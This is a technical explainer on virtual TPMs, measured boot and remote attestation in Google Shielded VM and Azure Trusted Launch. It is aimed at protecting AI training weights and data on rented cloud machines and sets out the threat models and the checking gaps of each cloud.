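# Virtual TPMs and Shielded VMs for AI Training on Rented Cloud Machines

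## Secure Boot, measured boot and the parties to a rented machine

A virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM) is software that a cloud provider attaches to a rented virtual machine to imitate a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component built into most current PCs and servers. It keeps a record of the software that the machine loaded while starting up and signs that record so that someone elsewhere can check it. Google Cloud offers vTPMs as part of Shielded VM, Microsoft Azure as part of Trusted Launch, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as NitroTPM. The three clouds differ in what they measure and in who checks the result.

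The signed record matters to people who train AI models on rented machines because a valuable model may sit for weeks on somebody else's computer. The tenant is the customer who rents the machine and runs the training job. The operator is the provider, including its staff and control software. A vTPM usually runs on the operator's side, so the tenant's evidence about the machine comes from software that the operator could in principle change.

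Tenants can respond to this in four ways. They can trust the operator and use the vTPM only to check their own virtual machine. They can pick an operator whose software keeps its own staff out. They can pick a virtual machine that holds the vTPM in memory encrypted by the processor. Or they can rent the whole server and check its physical TPM.

### Who controls which layer

A rented training machine is a stack of layers, each dependent on the ones beneath it. The hypervisor is the operator's software that divides a physical server (the host) into virtual machines (the guests). A bare-metal node is a whole server rented to one tenant, with no operator hypervisor under the tenant's operating system. The table has the hardware in the bottom row, and the machine starts from there upwards.

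| Layer | What it does | Control in a virtual machine | Control on a bare-metal node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training software | Runs the job on the GPUs | Tenant | Tenant |
| Kernel | Core of the operating system | Tenant, through the disk image | Tenant |
| Bootloader | Finds and loads the kernel | Tenant, through the disk image | Tenant |
| Guest firmware | Starts the virtual machine | Operator | Absent |
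| Hypervisor and vTPM | Divide the server; record and sign the guest's boot | Operator | Absent |
| Host firmware | Starts the physical server | Operator | Operator installs it; the tenant's system boots directly on it |
| Hardware, with GPUs and physical TPM | Computes and stores | Operator | Operator owns it; the tenant has sole use during the rental |

The hypervisor can read and change the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory and isolates it from the hypervisor. Renting bare metal removes the hypervisor, but the operator still owns the building, the board and usually the firmware on it.

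The tenant needs to protect the weights, checkpoints, training data, code and cloud credentials on this stack. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and checkpoints are copies of them that the job saves periodically so it can resume after a crash. A thief needs only one good copy of the weights. The training data may be licensed or personal, and the code contains methods that the tenant developed at some expense. Both also need protection against tampering, since altering either can alter the model. Cloud credentials, the tokens the machine uses to read storage or start other machines, are easy to overlook. Someone who steals them may be able to download the checkpoints from storage without accessing the training machine again.

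*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, describes a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret from the people who hold the device. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device has sent acceptable evidence about its own state. The RFC extends this pattern to any confidential data. A training tenant can also use it, keeping the keys for datasets and checkpoints on a separate server until the rented machine has sent acceptable evidence of how it booted.

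### Secure Boot blocks, measured boot records

Secure Boot is part of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs and servers. Before the firmware runs a piece of boot software, it checks the software against a deny list of revoked certificates and hashes (short fingerprints computed from files) and an allow list of trusted ones. The software runs only if it matches the allow list and does not match the deny list, according to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). Two further sets of keys control who may edit the lists.

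The firmware checks the bootloader, the bootloader usually checks the kernel, and some kernels check drivers. A flaw in one validly signed program can therefore let an attacker bypass the later checks. BootHole, a flaw in the GRUB bootloader common on Linux, let an attacker run arbitrary code at boot through a malformed configuration file. BlackLotus exploited a Windows bootloader flaw to stop enforcement from the bootloader stage onwards, while affected machines still reported Secure Boot as active and enforcing. Vendors respond to such flaws by adding entries to the deny list, but in both cases some devices lacked the memory to hold all the entries.

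Secure Boot also cannot by itself prove its state to an outside party. To find out remotely what a machine loaded, a tenant needs measured boot.

In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage and sends it to the TPM before passing control. For example, the firmware measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. Measured boot does not stop a malicious component from running. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how operating systems use the TPM, distinguishes verified boot, which checks components before they run, from measured boot, which collects evidence that a remote party can examine afterwards. The two mechanisms are independent, and the NSA warns administrators not to assume that a machine with TPM attestation also has Secure Boot enabled.

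### The extend rule

The TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which a typical TPM 2.0 has 24. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which means hashing the old value together with the new measurement:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)
```

Here H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. For example, suppose a register starts at zero and the boot has two events, where *a* is the hash of the bootloader and *b* is the hash of the kernel.

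```
Start:            P0 = 000...0
Bootloader:       P1 = H(P0 || a)
Kernel:           P2 = H(P1 || b) = H( H(P0 || a) || b )
```

If the same two events arrived in the opposite order, the register would end at H( H(P0 || b) || a ). This value differs because the hash function receives different input, so the final value depends on the order of the events as well as the events themselves.

Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader with a malicious one whose hash is *m*. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register already holds Q1 = H(P0 || m) when the attacker's code gets control. That code can extend false digests for whatever it loads next, including the honest kernel's *b*, but H(Q1 || b) is not P2. To hide, the attacker must find a value x for which H(Q1 || x) = P2. That would mean two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find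 such an x for SHA-256. Extending extra digests first does not help, because the attacker then faces the same problem from a new register value. The older TPM 1.2 standard supports only SHA-1, for which researchers have produced collisions. For that reason, *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide to checking network devices through their TPMs, recommends TPM 2.0.

The guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the code that takes the first measurement works correctly. A verifier has to assume this, because nothing earlier in the boot has checked that code. Fedorkow and colleagues call it the Root of Trust for Measurement, and in a virtual machine it normally comes from the operator. The second condition is that nobody can reset the registers without also restarting the measuring code. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks on physical TPM chips that broke this condition by resetting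 the chip while the computer kept running, then feeding it the measurements of a clean boot.

By convention, different registers record measurements of different parts of the boot. PCR 0 covers the platform firmware, PCR 4 the bootloader, PCR 7 the Secure Boot keys and settings, and PCRs 8 and 9 whatever the bootloader measures. A tenant can therefore update a kernel without changing the firmware value.

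A checker cannot recover the list of measured programs from a final PCR value, so the machine also keeps an event log with one entry per measurement. The log is unsigned, so the checker replays it, extending each logged digest in turn, and compares the result with the PCR. If the values match, the log accurately records what went into the PCR.

Replay cannot show that the boot software measured everything it should have. Lacko and Švenda tested this on Linux by recording all traffic between virtual machines and their software TPMs, using systemd versions from 2020 to 2025 (systemd starts services on most Linux systems). They found undocumented changes of behaviour and wide differences between systems. Some setups with an encrypted main disk produced inconsistent measurements, which made remote attestation ineffective there. A tenant would benefit from booting the exact image several times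 and comparing the registers before relying on them.

The record also mostly covers startup, so ten days into a training run, the boot registers still hold the measurements taken when the machine booted. Linux can keep measuring files as it opens them, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave out continuous checking of a running system's memory because they consider it an unsolved research problem.

### Keys, quotes and sealing

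A PCR value is useful to a distant tenant only if the tenant can verify that it came from a particular TPM. Two keys make this possible. One is the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM and identifies it, usually with a certificate from the maker. For a vTPM, the maker is the cloud provider. *Virtual Trusted Platform Module for Shielded VMs* (Zimmerman, 2018) explains that a Google certificate authority certifies the endorsement keys of Google's vTPMs. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) compares the endorsement key, when used for identification, to a serial number. The key does not sign statements about the machine.

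The TPM signs quotes with an attestation key that it generates internally. It never releases the private half and uses the key to sign only structures that the TPM itself has produced. Without that restriction, malicious software could make up a set of PCR values and have the TPM sign it. The checker also needs proof that the attestation key belongs to the machine in question, because a compromised machine could otherwise pass along a quote from a healthy one. Fedorkow and colleagues solve this for network equipment by putting the same device serial number in the certificates for the attestation key and the device's identity key.

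A quote is a set of PCR values signed with the attestation key, together with a nonce, a fresh random number. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The checker picks a nonce and sends it to the machine with a list of the PCRs it wants.
2. The TPM reads those registers and signs their values along with the nonce.
3. The machine returns the quote and the event log.
4. The checker verifies the signature and the nonce, replays the log against the signed values, and compares the entries that matter with known good ones.

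The nonce prevents the machine from reusing a quote from before a compromise. Step 4 takes most of the practical work, because somebody has to supply the known good values. A tenant can compute the hash of its own kernel, but it depends on the vendor or operator for firmware hashes, and the NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published them.

The names for the parties come from Birkholz and colleagues. The attester, here the guest with its vTPM, produces the evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and reports a result. The relying party acts on that result, as when a key server releases the key to a checkpoint. One organisation can fill several of these roles. A tenant may run its own verifier next to its key server or use the operator's, in which case the operator vouches for its own machine.

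Sealing does a similar job without a remote party. The TPM encrypts a secret, usually a disk key, and releases it only when chosen PCRs hold chosen values. In Zimmerman's example, malware overwrites part of the kernel, so the kernel's measurement changes at the next boot and the disk stays locked. The attacker may have had full control of the machine until that restart but does not keep it afterwards.

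Legitimate updates change measurements too. Most Secure Boot allow lists rely on Microsoft certificates from 2011 that expire between June and October 2026, and Microsoft has issued replacements dated 2023. PCR 7 records the allow list, so installing the new certificates changes its value, and the TPM will not release a secret sealed to the old value. To avoid this, an administrator can use TPM 2.0 to seal the secret to a signed policy and sign a new policy before each update.

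### Why the TPM is software

A server normally has one physical TPM, while the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM)?* gives 25 to 30 virtual machines as typical for one host. The guests cannot sensibly share the chip, because its registers already hold the record of the host's own boot. If every guest extended the same registers, the result would depend on the order in which the guests started. A guest that rebooted would also need the registers reset to zero, which would erase every other machine's record. Even a large GPU machine that fills a whole server gains little from having no other guests, since the chip's registers still record the operator's boot rather than the guest's.

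In *vTPM* (2006), Berger, Cáceres and colleagues at IBM built software that gives each virtual machine what looks like a private TPM, an approach that is now standard. The guest sends ordinary TPM commands, and the hypervisor passes them to a software TPM running outside the guest. Because of this arrangement, Lacko and Švenda could record every command without changing the guest, by placing a relay between the hypervisor and the software TPM.

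A vTPM imitates a TPM chip's commands but not its physical protection. The chip keeps its permanent storage inside its package. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a review of confidential computing in public clouds, points out that a vTPM typically keeps that storage in a file on the host. The file is often encrypted, but encryption alone does not stop someone from damaging it or replacing it with an older copy. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) likewise ties a vTPM's security to the hypervisor beneath it. According to the NSA, a vTPM with no link to a physical TPM or other security hardware does not satisfy the US Defense Department's requirement for a TPM.

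### Six adversaries

How useful these protections are to a tenant depends on which adversary the tenant is worried about. Six adversaries cover the cases that matter for a training job.

1. An intruder inside the guest, who got in through, say, a poisoned software package or a stolen login. With administrator rights this person can read everything the job can read, and will want to survive a reboot.
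2. The tenant's own administrator, who has legitimate rights in the cloud account and may be able to copy disks, swap the boot image or turn Secure Boot off.
3. Another tenant, who rents a neighbouring virtual machine on the same server, or who rented the same bare-metal node last week and may have left altered firmware behind.
4. An outsider who has taken over the hypervisor, for instance by breaking out of another virtual machine. This attacker can read and change the memory of ordinary guests.
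5. An operator employee with access to the hosts, to the control software or to the data centre itself.
6. A state that compels the operator. It can demand anything the operator is able to do, including the use of its signing keys, and may forbid the operator to tell the tenant.

The last three can work beneath the guest, and a hostile hypervisor changes what a quote means. In their review, Eisoldt and colleagues treat the cloud provider as untrusted and assume the attacker may control all the privileged software on the host. They leave out attacks on availability because whoever runs the server can always switch it off.

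## Google Shielded VM: comparing each boot with a stored baseline

Google's Shielded VM and Microsoft's Trusted Launch are designed for tenants who trust their cloud provider but worry about what happens inside their own virtual machines. Both companies assume that tenants accept the hypervisor, and the staff who run it, when they rent the machine. They focus on malware that starts before the operating system, stolen credentials, and insiders at the customer's company.

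Firewalls and intrusion detection start only once the operating system has loaded, so malware that runs earlier can hide from them. Google Cloud's *Use Shielded VMs to strengthen cloud security* describes two main kinds of this malware. Bootkits infect the disk's boot record and take control before the operating system starts. Rootkits hide themselves and keep privileged access, often by modifying the kernel. According to Microsoft's *Announcing preview of Azure Trusted Launch for virtual machines*, such malware has the kernel's privileges and typically uses them to record passwords, copy private files and steal keys and credentials. Bawa and Simakov (2019), in *Shielded VM*, warn that an infected machine can keep booting in a compromised state even after its owner installs legitimate software.

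Bawa and Simakov, who worked on the product at Google, also list malicious insiders within the customer's organisation as a threat. Zimmerman writes that a TPM's root keys cannot leave it, so neither a compromised operating system nor a highly privileged project administrator can copy them. This also protects the keys from someone who steals an administrator's login, since the thief has the same powers as the administrator.

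Trusting the provider is partly a practical choice, because no check of the guest's boot can stop a hostile operator from reading an ordinary guest's memory. Zimmerman also writes that, to earn this trust, Google requires signatures on the firmware, bootloader, kernel and base operating system of its servers, and has a second engineer review any code that runs in production. If the tenant trusts the operator, the operator's side is a good place to keep the vTPM. Microsoft describes its own as running in a secure environment "outside the reach of any VM", which protects it from an intruder who controls the guest. This approach assumes that a stolen login or a poisoned software package is more likely than a hostile operator. That seems right for most tenants, though neither company offers incident figures to support it.

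### From signed firmware to the baseline

Google released Shielded VM as a beta in 2018 and made it generally available in April 2019. A year later, Google made it the default on Compute Engine, its virtual machine service, at no extra charge (Bawa, 2020, *Security, simplified*). Tenants can switch three options on or off separately: Secure Boot, the vTPM and integrity monitoring, which compares each boot with a stored baseline.

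The guest starts on UEFI firmware that Google builds and signs. Google verifies this signature with its internal certificate authority even when Secure Boot is off, according to Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview*. If Secure Boot is on and blocks a component, the machine's serial console log shows a "Security Violation".

Secure Boot is off by default. Bawa explained in 2020 that some customers use unsigned drivers, and Google Cloud's *Modifying Shielded VM options on a VM instance* still lists the same default and gives much the same reason. It adds that GPU drivers are affected most often, because many Linux images don't load unsigned kernel modules when Secure Boot is on. Tenants who train models are therefore among the most likely to leave it off. Google recommends turning it on after checking that a representative test machine still boots.

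A company can set a policy that all its new machines must be Shielded VMs. Bawa and Simakov wrote in 2019 that the policy requires a suitable disk image, the vTPM and integrity monitoring. That list doesn't include Secure Boot, so a security team should check for it separately. Google's Security Command Center can list the machines with Secure Boot turned off.

The vTPM and integrity monitoring are on by default. At the first boot, the vTPM takes a set of measurements, which Google stores as the machine's "integrity policy baseline". On every later boot, integrity monitoring compares the new measurements with the baseline and gives one result for early boot, from the start of the firmware until the bootloader takes over, and another for late boot, from then until the operating system kernel takes over.

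Google compares only some of the registers it records. The table shows the registers' typical contents as listed by Google Cloud, but the actual contents can vary with the operating system and its configuration.

| System and stage | Compared with the baseline | Recorded only |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, early boot | PCR 4 (the shim, a small signed program that starts the main bootloader); PCR 7 (Secure Boot policy) | PCR 0 |
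| Linux, late boot | PCR 4 (now also the second-stage bootloader and kernel); PCR 7 | PCR 0; PCR 5 (partition table) |
| Windows, early boot | PCR 4 (boot manager and boot attempts); PCR 7 | PCR 0; PCR 5 |
| Windows, late boot | PCR 4; PCR 7; PCR 11 (BitLocker disk encryption); PCR 13 (kernel and boot drivers); PCR 14 (boot authorities) | PCR 0; PCR 5; PCR 12 (data events) |

PCR 4 appears at both stages because Google takes two snapshots of it. On Linux, the early snapshot covers the shim, and the late one also includes everything the boot has added since. A changed kernel therefore passes the early check and fails the late one.

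The Linux list omits PCR 8 and PCR 9. The GRUB bootloader can record its commands and the files it reads in those registers, including the kernel's command line and the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system that the kernel uses while starting). An intruder who altered only the ramdisk might therefore not trigger an alert. Tenants can request a quote that covers both registers and check it themselves. The comparison also does not cover training code, containers and most libraries, because they load later.

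### Reading the log and updating the baseline

Google writes the results to the tenant's Cloud Logging service. Each start of the machine has a boot counter, and the events from one boot share the same number. When an administrator installs a new kernel and restarts the machine, the log should show this sequence:

1. A startup event records the new boot.
2. The early-boot report passes.
3. The late-boot report fails, because PCR 4 has changed.
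4. The administrator confirms that the new kernel explains the failure and updates the baseline, and the log records the update.
5. New early-boot and late-boot reports pass against the new baseline.

Each report contains the measured values and the baseline values, so the administrator can see which register changed. The entry numbers seldom match the PCR numbers, and the same number can refer to different registers in the two lists. Google Cloud warns about this in its instructions for diagnosing failures.

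A failed comparison does not stop the machine, so a training job could keep running with its credentials in place. Google advises the tenant to stop the machine and investigate if the failure is unexpected. Tenants can automate the response by sending the log entries to another service, such as a function that shuts the machine down. To withhold secrets from the machine until it passes, a tenant needs sealing or a separate key server.

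Google's command for updating the baseline copies the measurements from the most recent boot. It takes no list of approved hashes, so it accepts whatever the machine last loaded. Any user with the right permission can use the command while the machine is running. By default, Google's instance administrator and security administrator roles have that permission, and both can also turn off Secure Boot.

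This weakens the defence against insiders. A malicious administrator could turn Secure Boot off, boot an altered kernel and update the baseline, and every later comparison would pass. Turning Secure Boot off and updating the baseline both leave log entries, so the protection depends on somebody else reading the log. A company can reduce the risk by creating custom roles that split these permissions and sending the log to a project that the machine's administrators cannot edit.

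### When the first boot was already bad

Google Cloud says the initial baseline comes from the "implicitly trusted boot image" used to create the machine. If that image already contains a rootkit, the rootkit's measurements become part of the baseline. Later boots with the same rootkit then pass, because integrity monitoring compares them with the first boot rather than with an independent list of good values.

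Secure Boot can catch some of these cases because it refuses an unsigned bootloader or kernel on the first boot, before a baseline exists. It won't catch a validly signed component with a known flaw that the deny list does not yet cover, or a malicious program that starts after the kernel.

The gap matters more for training than for a long-lived database server, because training clusters often create machines from a template for one job and delete them afterwards. Each new machine gets its own baseline at its first boot, so a machine that never restarts has no later boot to compare. If an attacker has altered the template's image, every machine starts out compromised and still matches its own baseline.

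A better reference is a set of measurements from an image that the tenant built and checked. The tenant boots the image on a test machine and saves the register values and event log. Each production machine must then provide matching evidence before the tenant's key server releases anything to it. This takes more work than Google's automatic baseline because every kernel update needs new reference values, but it applies the same check to a machine's first boot as to later ones.

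### What Google puts in PCR 0

A tenant can learn little from PCR 0, the firmware register. Google departs from the industry's PC firmware profile and records only three things there: a firmware version, the memory encryption technology in use, and a separator that marks the end of the measurements.

A sample log in Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* includes the version entry. It decodes to the text "GCE Virtual Firmware v2". The documentation for a Go software package on pkg.go.dev gives the format of the second entry, which is 32 bytes long: a fixed 16-byte label, one byte for whether the machine is confidential, and 15 reserved bytes. Put together, the calculation looks like this:

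```
Start:        P0 = 000...0
Version:      P1 = H(P0 || H("GCE Virtual Firmware v2"))
Encryption:   P2 = H(P1 || H(label || flag || reserved bytes))
Separator:    P3 = H(P2 || H(separator))
```

None of these inputs is a hash of the firmware's code. Two different builds that both reported version 2 and used the same encryption setting would produce the same PCR 0. A tenant therefore cannot use PCR 0 to verify that a particular build is running, or to detect a backdoor in a build that reports the usual version. The value stays fixed for the life of a virtual machine. New machines get a different value only after a major firmware version or a change of encryption technology. Integrity monitoring ignores PCR 0 when comparing boots.

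The sample log contains the address of a signed file for the firmware, and the file's name includes a long hash. But the address is in an informational entry with an all-zero digest, and machines do not extend entries of that type into any PCR. The quote therefore does not cover the entry, so software in the guest could alter it without causing a mismatch when a verifier replays the log. Google lets tenants check a hash of the firmware on some confidential VMs, where the processor measures the firmware.

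Because PCR 0 records so little, a disk key sealed to it still works after routine firmware patches, and Google Cloud recommends PCR 0 and PCR 7 as stable values for access policies. But a policy that requires the expected PCR 0 value checks only a version name and an encryption flag. The tenant still has to trust Google about the firmware itself, and all the later measurements depend on that firmware.

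### Inside Google's vTPM

Zimmerman described in unusual detail how Google built the vTPM in 2018. Google started with code that IBM had published, which was extracted automatically from the source code in the TPM 2.0 specification. It replaced that code's cryptography with its own library, BoringSSL, because the original cryptography had been audited and tested less. Google also continuously ran the industry's TPM compliance tests and Microsoft's hardware tests, and fed the code large numbers of malformed inputs to find bugs. These steps make it less likely that a guest could break into its vTPM by sending it a malicious command.

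The vTPM holds private keys and customer secrets that have to survive a restart. Google stores them encrypted in Spanner, its distributed database, and reading them also requires a ticket showing the end user's permission. Stored this way, they are better protected than in a file on the host, which is the common arrangement. Google also encrypts the vTPM's data in transit when it moves a running virtual machine to another server.

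While the virtual machine runs, the vTPM's contents are in plain text in the host's memory, and Zimmerman pointed out that the guest's own memory is too. The processor's ordinary memory protections stop even an intruder with root access in the guest from reading the vTPM, but they don't stop the hypervisor, which could in principle copy the vTPM's signing keys. These protections therefore suit a tenant who trusts Google and is worried about intruders in the guest.

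Google permanently ties each vTPM to the virtual machine it was created for, which helps protect against an insider who copies disks. If a Windows machine encrypts its boot disk with BitLocker and keeps the key in the vTPM, an administrator can restore a snapshot of the disk on another machine but cannot decrypt it there, because that machine has a different vTPM. The owner can't decrypt the snapshot there either if something happens to the original machine, so Google strongly recommends saving the recovery key somewhere safe. A tenant who seals a key for checkpoints should also keep a copy outside the vTPM. Clearing the vTPM deletes the secrets stored in it, and Google logs a separate event when that happens.

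### How an outside party checks the keys

Remote verifiers can get a vTPM's public keys from Google through the Compute Engine API. According to Google Cloud, a request for a machine's "shielded identity" returns an encryption key and a signing key. The verifier can use the encryption key to encrypt data so that only that vTPM can read it, and the signing key to verify the vTPM's signatures.

The verifier can belong to another organisation. A code example on GitHub, GitHub's *Snippet which uses GCE Compute API to retrieve the ekCert encryption*, has the machine's owner create a role with just the permission to read the keys, and then grant that role to an account at another domain. The full check would go roughly as follows:

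1. The owner gives the verifier permission to read the machine's identity.
2. The verifier requests the machine's signing key directly from Google.
3. The verifier runs the usual quote exchange with the machine and confirms that the signature traces back to the key it got from Google.

The verifier must get the key from Google rather than from the machine, because an intruder on the machine could supply a key made in ordinary software and sign false values with it.

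Certificates offer a second way to check the key. The host gets a certificate for the vTPM's attestation key from Google's certificate authority and puts it in the vTPM's permanent storage, where guest software can read it. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM vTPM non-volatile storage contents* lists the storage addresses for two such certificates, one for each type of key. Google documents this for its confidential VMs, so a tenant using ordinary VMs should check that the certificate is there before relying on it.

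Google's tutorial *vTPM Remote Attestation on Confidential Virtual Machine* notes that its sample verify command does not check the attestation key's certificate. A tenant who copies that command into a production system needs to add the check or use the API's key.

Both routes rely on Google, which either supplies the key through its API or signs the certificate through its certificate authority. Developers' notes on Google attestation, mirrored by Hack Liberty, list this problem under the heading "We have to trust Google". The notes also list the vTPM's lack of an endorsement key certificate as a problem, but Google's current documents describe certificates for the attestation key. A certificate shows that Google vouches for the vTPM, and the tenant must still decide how much to rely on that.

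### The Titan chip and the missing link

In 2018 Google seemed to be planning something stronger based on Titan, a security chip it had designed for its servers. Zimmerman wrote that Titan would give Google a hardware root of trust "that we can chain all the way to vTPM". Such a chain could connect the software that signs a tenant's quotes to a physical chip.

Titan sits between a server's processor and the flash memory that holds its boot firmware. When the server powers on, Titan holds the processor in reset until it has verified its own firmware and then the server's. Savagaonkar and Porter (2017), in *Titan in depth*, call this "first-instruction integrity", meaning that Google knows which boot firmware ran from the first instruction onwards. Each Titan chip also has its own key, which Google registers during manufacturing. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January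 2025, describes essentially the same design.

Google uses Titan to control which servers can do work. Each server needs a credential to communicate with the rest of Google's fleet. According to Google Cloud, Titan decrypts the credential only if the server has booted the firmware and software that Google intended. When Google fixes a flaw in the kernel, it issues new credentials that work only with the fixed version and revokes the old ones. A server that still runs the flawed kernel gets no jobs or user data until Google updates it.

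Google runs a second check before it places work on a server. Its job scheduler requests signed measurements from the server's security chips and compares them with a policy for that machine, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*. The jobs that require the server to pass include customers' virtual machines. Most failures come from bugs in software updates, but the check would also catch some malicious changes.

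This helps the tenant indirectly. An attacker who breaks out of one virtual machine and alters the host's boot software should lose control of the host at its next restart. But Google does the checking, using its own policies and list of chips. Its documents describe no way for a tenant to receive a Titan measurement or challenge the chip on the host.

The vTPM's certificate does not supply the link either. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* lists evidence tying a certificate to a physical processor only for hardware-based attestation certificates, which come from AMD and Intel processors. Google classifies vTPM-based attestation as "software attested", with the host's hypervisor managing the vTPM and Google controlling both the vTPM and the firmware. Google may have built an internal chain from Titan to the vTPM since 2018, but tenants have no published way to verify one.

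Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (last updated in September 2024) is consistent with this division. It lists rogue insiders with physical or administrative access among the threats to Google's infrastructure and describes internal controls against them, such as requiring more than one person for administrative actions. But it points to Confidential Computing, the product line that includes Google's confidential VMs, for protection against a malicious hypervisor.

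### Tying a cluster node to its machine

Google's Kubernetes service uses the vTPM more narrowly, in a way that fits the provider-trusted view well. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a cluster of machines, called nodes. Many training jobs use it to spread work over dozens or hundreds of GPU machines. A new node must prove to the cluster's control plane that it belongs before it can receive work and secrets.

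The node starts with a temporary bootstrap credential, which it uses to request a proper certificate. Google keeps this credential in the node's metadata, where a compromised container might be able to read it. An attacker could then use it to impersonate a node and collect the cluster's secrets. Saboori and Simakov report in *Exploring container security* that a security researcher gained full access to a cluster by exploiting this process.

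Google's answer, Shielded GKE Nodes (GKE is Google Kubernetes Engine), makes the stolen credential much less useful. By itself it can only submit a certificate request. The control plane approves the request automatically only if it includes an attestation from the node's vTPM and passes three checks, as Google Cloud sets out:

- The node is a virtual machine in one of Google's data centres.
- It belongs to the group of machines that Google created for this cluster.
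- The certificate is for the node that is asking for it.

An attacker who copies the credential to a laptop fails these checks, because the laptop has no vTPM that Google recognises. Shopify, an early customer, had been running a proxy on each of its thousands of nodes to keep containers away from the credentials. A Shopify engineer told Saboori and Simakov that the vTPM method let the company turn the proxies off. For a training tenant, the feature makes it harder for an attacker with a stolen credential to add a fake node that receives dataset keys or a copy of the model.

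Google turns Shielded GKE Nodes on by default, and tenants using the fully managed Autopilot mode cannot turn it off. The three checks cover the node's identity but not whether it booted a clean kernel. Integrity monitoring is a separate setting that is on by default for groups of nodes, while Secure Boot is also off by default here. A real node with a rootkit in its original image could therefore pass the identity checks, join the cluster and match its own baseline.

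## Azure Trusted Launch: where the virtual TPM runs and who verifies it

Trusted Launch is Microsoft's counterpart to Shielded VM, but its vTPM runs inside the tenant's own virtual machine, in memory that the guest's operating system cannot read. Another difference is that a separate Microsoft service checks a signed quote from each machine.

### What Microsoft turns on

Trusted Launch combines Secure Boot, a vTPM and boot integrity monitoring. Microsoft has offered it since November 2021 at no extra cost. It works on Azure's Generation 2 machines, which boot through UEFI, and tenants can switch each feature on or off separately. Microsoft's default turns on both Secure Boot and the vTPM, unlike Google's.

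Microsoft introduced that default in stages. *Trusted launch as default for VMs deployed through the Azure portal* (Microsoft, 2023) covered machines created through the website from August 2023, and *Trusted launch as default for VMs deployed through PowerShell and CLI* (Microsoft, 2023) added the command-line tools in November. Large training clusters are usually created with templates or tools such as Terraform, which had to wait until May 2025 for a public preview, announced in *Trusted launch Default for new Azure virtual machine* (Kundnani, 2025). Microsoft still listed it as a preview in June 2026, but by August Petri's *Microsoft Makes Trusted Launch the Default for New Azure Gen2 Virtual Machines* had reported general availability. Tenants who use templates, Terraform or Azure's programming libraries must still register each subscription once before the default applies.

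Even then, it applies only if the machine size, the image and the disk all support Trusted Launch. If one of them doesn't, the deployment still succeeds, according to Petri, but the tenant gets a standard machine without the protections. A tenant whose key server depends on the vTPM should request Trusted Launch explicitly in the template and check the security type of the resulting machines. Existing machines keep their old settings, although Microsoft now lets tenants upgrade most of them in place.

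Boot integrity monitoring requires more setup than the other two features. It needs the Guest Attestation extension, a Microsoft program that runs inside the guest. If the extension is missing, Microsoft Defender for Cloud, the company's security monitoring service, issues a low-severity recommendation to install it. Alerts also require Defender's enhanced security features, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ*. A machine with only the default settings may therefore have a vTPM that records every boot without anyone checking the record.

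### From the boot log to an alert

Once the tenant has installed the extension, an attestation goes roughly like this:

1. The extension obtains a quote from the vTPM and sends it, with the boot log, to Microsoft Azure Attestation, the company's verification service.
2. Azure Attestation checks that the quote came from this machine's vTPM and compares the log with a trusted baseline.
3. Defender for Cloud shows the result as a health status. If the attestation failed, it raises a medium-severity alert.

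The checks happen after each boot and periodically afterwards. The periodic checks still concern only the last boot, so they add less than you might expect from how often they run.

Microsoft gives two reasons why an attestation can fail. The log may deviate from the baseline, which can mean that the machine loaded untrusted modules. Or the service may be unable to confirm that the quote came from that machine's vTPM, which can mean that malware is intercepting traffic to the vTPM. The FAQ adds a third case, an extension that has stopped responding. Malware could have stopped it, but so could an administrator of the guest, since the extension is an ordinary program there. An administrator still cannot use the extension to forge a quote, because the signing key stays in the vTPM.

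Microsoft's FAQ names only one condition of the baseline: Secure Boot must be on. A machine with it off always fails, so an insider who turns it off to hide an altered kernel, as is possible on Google Cloud, should trigger an alert on Azure. But tenants can suppress the alert, and Microsoft suggests doing so if they have a good reason to run without Secure Boot. Some Linux GPU drivers are such a reason, so a training team may lose this check on the machines that hold its model.

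Secure Boot can also block a kernel driver while letting the machine start. Defender then raises a low-severity alert about an untrusted kernel module. Microsoft says there is no immediate threat, since the driver did not load, but advises the tenant to find out where the driver came from.

Microsoft classes the boot attestation alerts as informational and shows them in Defender for Cloud, not in the separate Defender portal that many security teams watch. A team that checks only that portal will miss them. As on Google Cloud, the job keeps running after a failed check, so withholding keys from a machine that fails still requires sealing them to the virtual TPM or using a separate key server.

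### What a tenant can check independently

Microsoft supplies the vTPM that signs the quote, the service that verifies it, and the product that raises the alert. This suits a tenant worried about an intruder in the guest, but it gives no independent evidence about Microsoft.

A tenant can replace the verifier with its own server. The vTPM's attestation key has a certificate that chains up to the Azure Virtual TPM Root Certificate Authority 2023, which Microsoft publishes and which is valid until June 2048. The server can run the quote exchange, use that root to check the signature, and compare the registers with reference values from a test machine. Intermediate certificates expire much sooner. The one Microsoft published with the root was valid from June 2023 to November 2025, so a tenant that runs its own verifier has to keep up with renewals.

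A tenant that runs this check doesn't rely on Azure Attestation or Defender for the decision and can choose its own baseline. For example, the tenant could accept a particular unsigned driver with Secure Boot off but reject every other change. The vTPM and its certificates still come from Microsoft.

In *OpenHCL*, a post from Microsoft's operating system group, Pulapaka (2024) writes that Trusted Launch chains its measurements to a hardware root of trust. However, the certificate chain that Microsoft publishes for tenants ends at Microsoft's own certificate authority, so checking it does not link a quote to any physical chip. Google's customers face the same gap between the Titan chip and the vTPM.

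### Virtual trust levels

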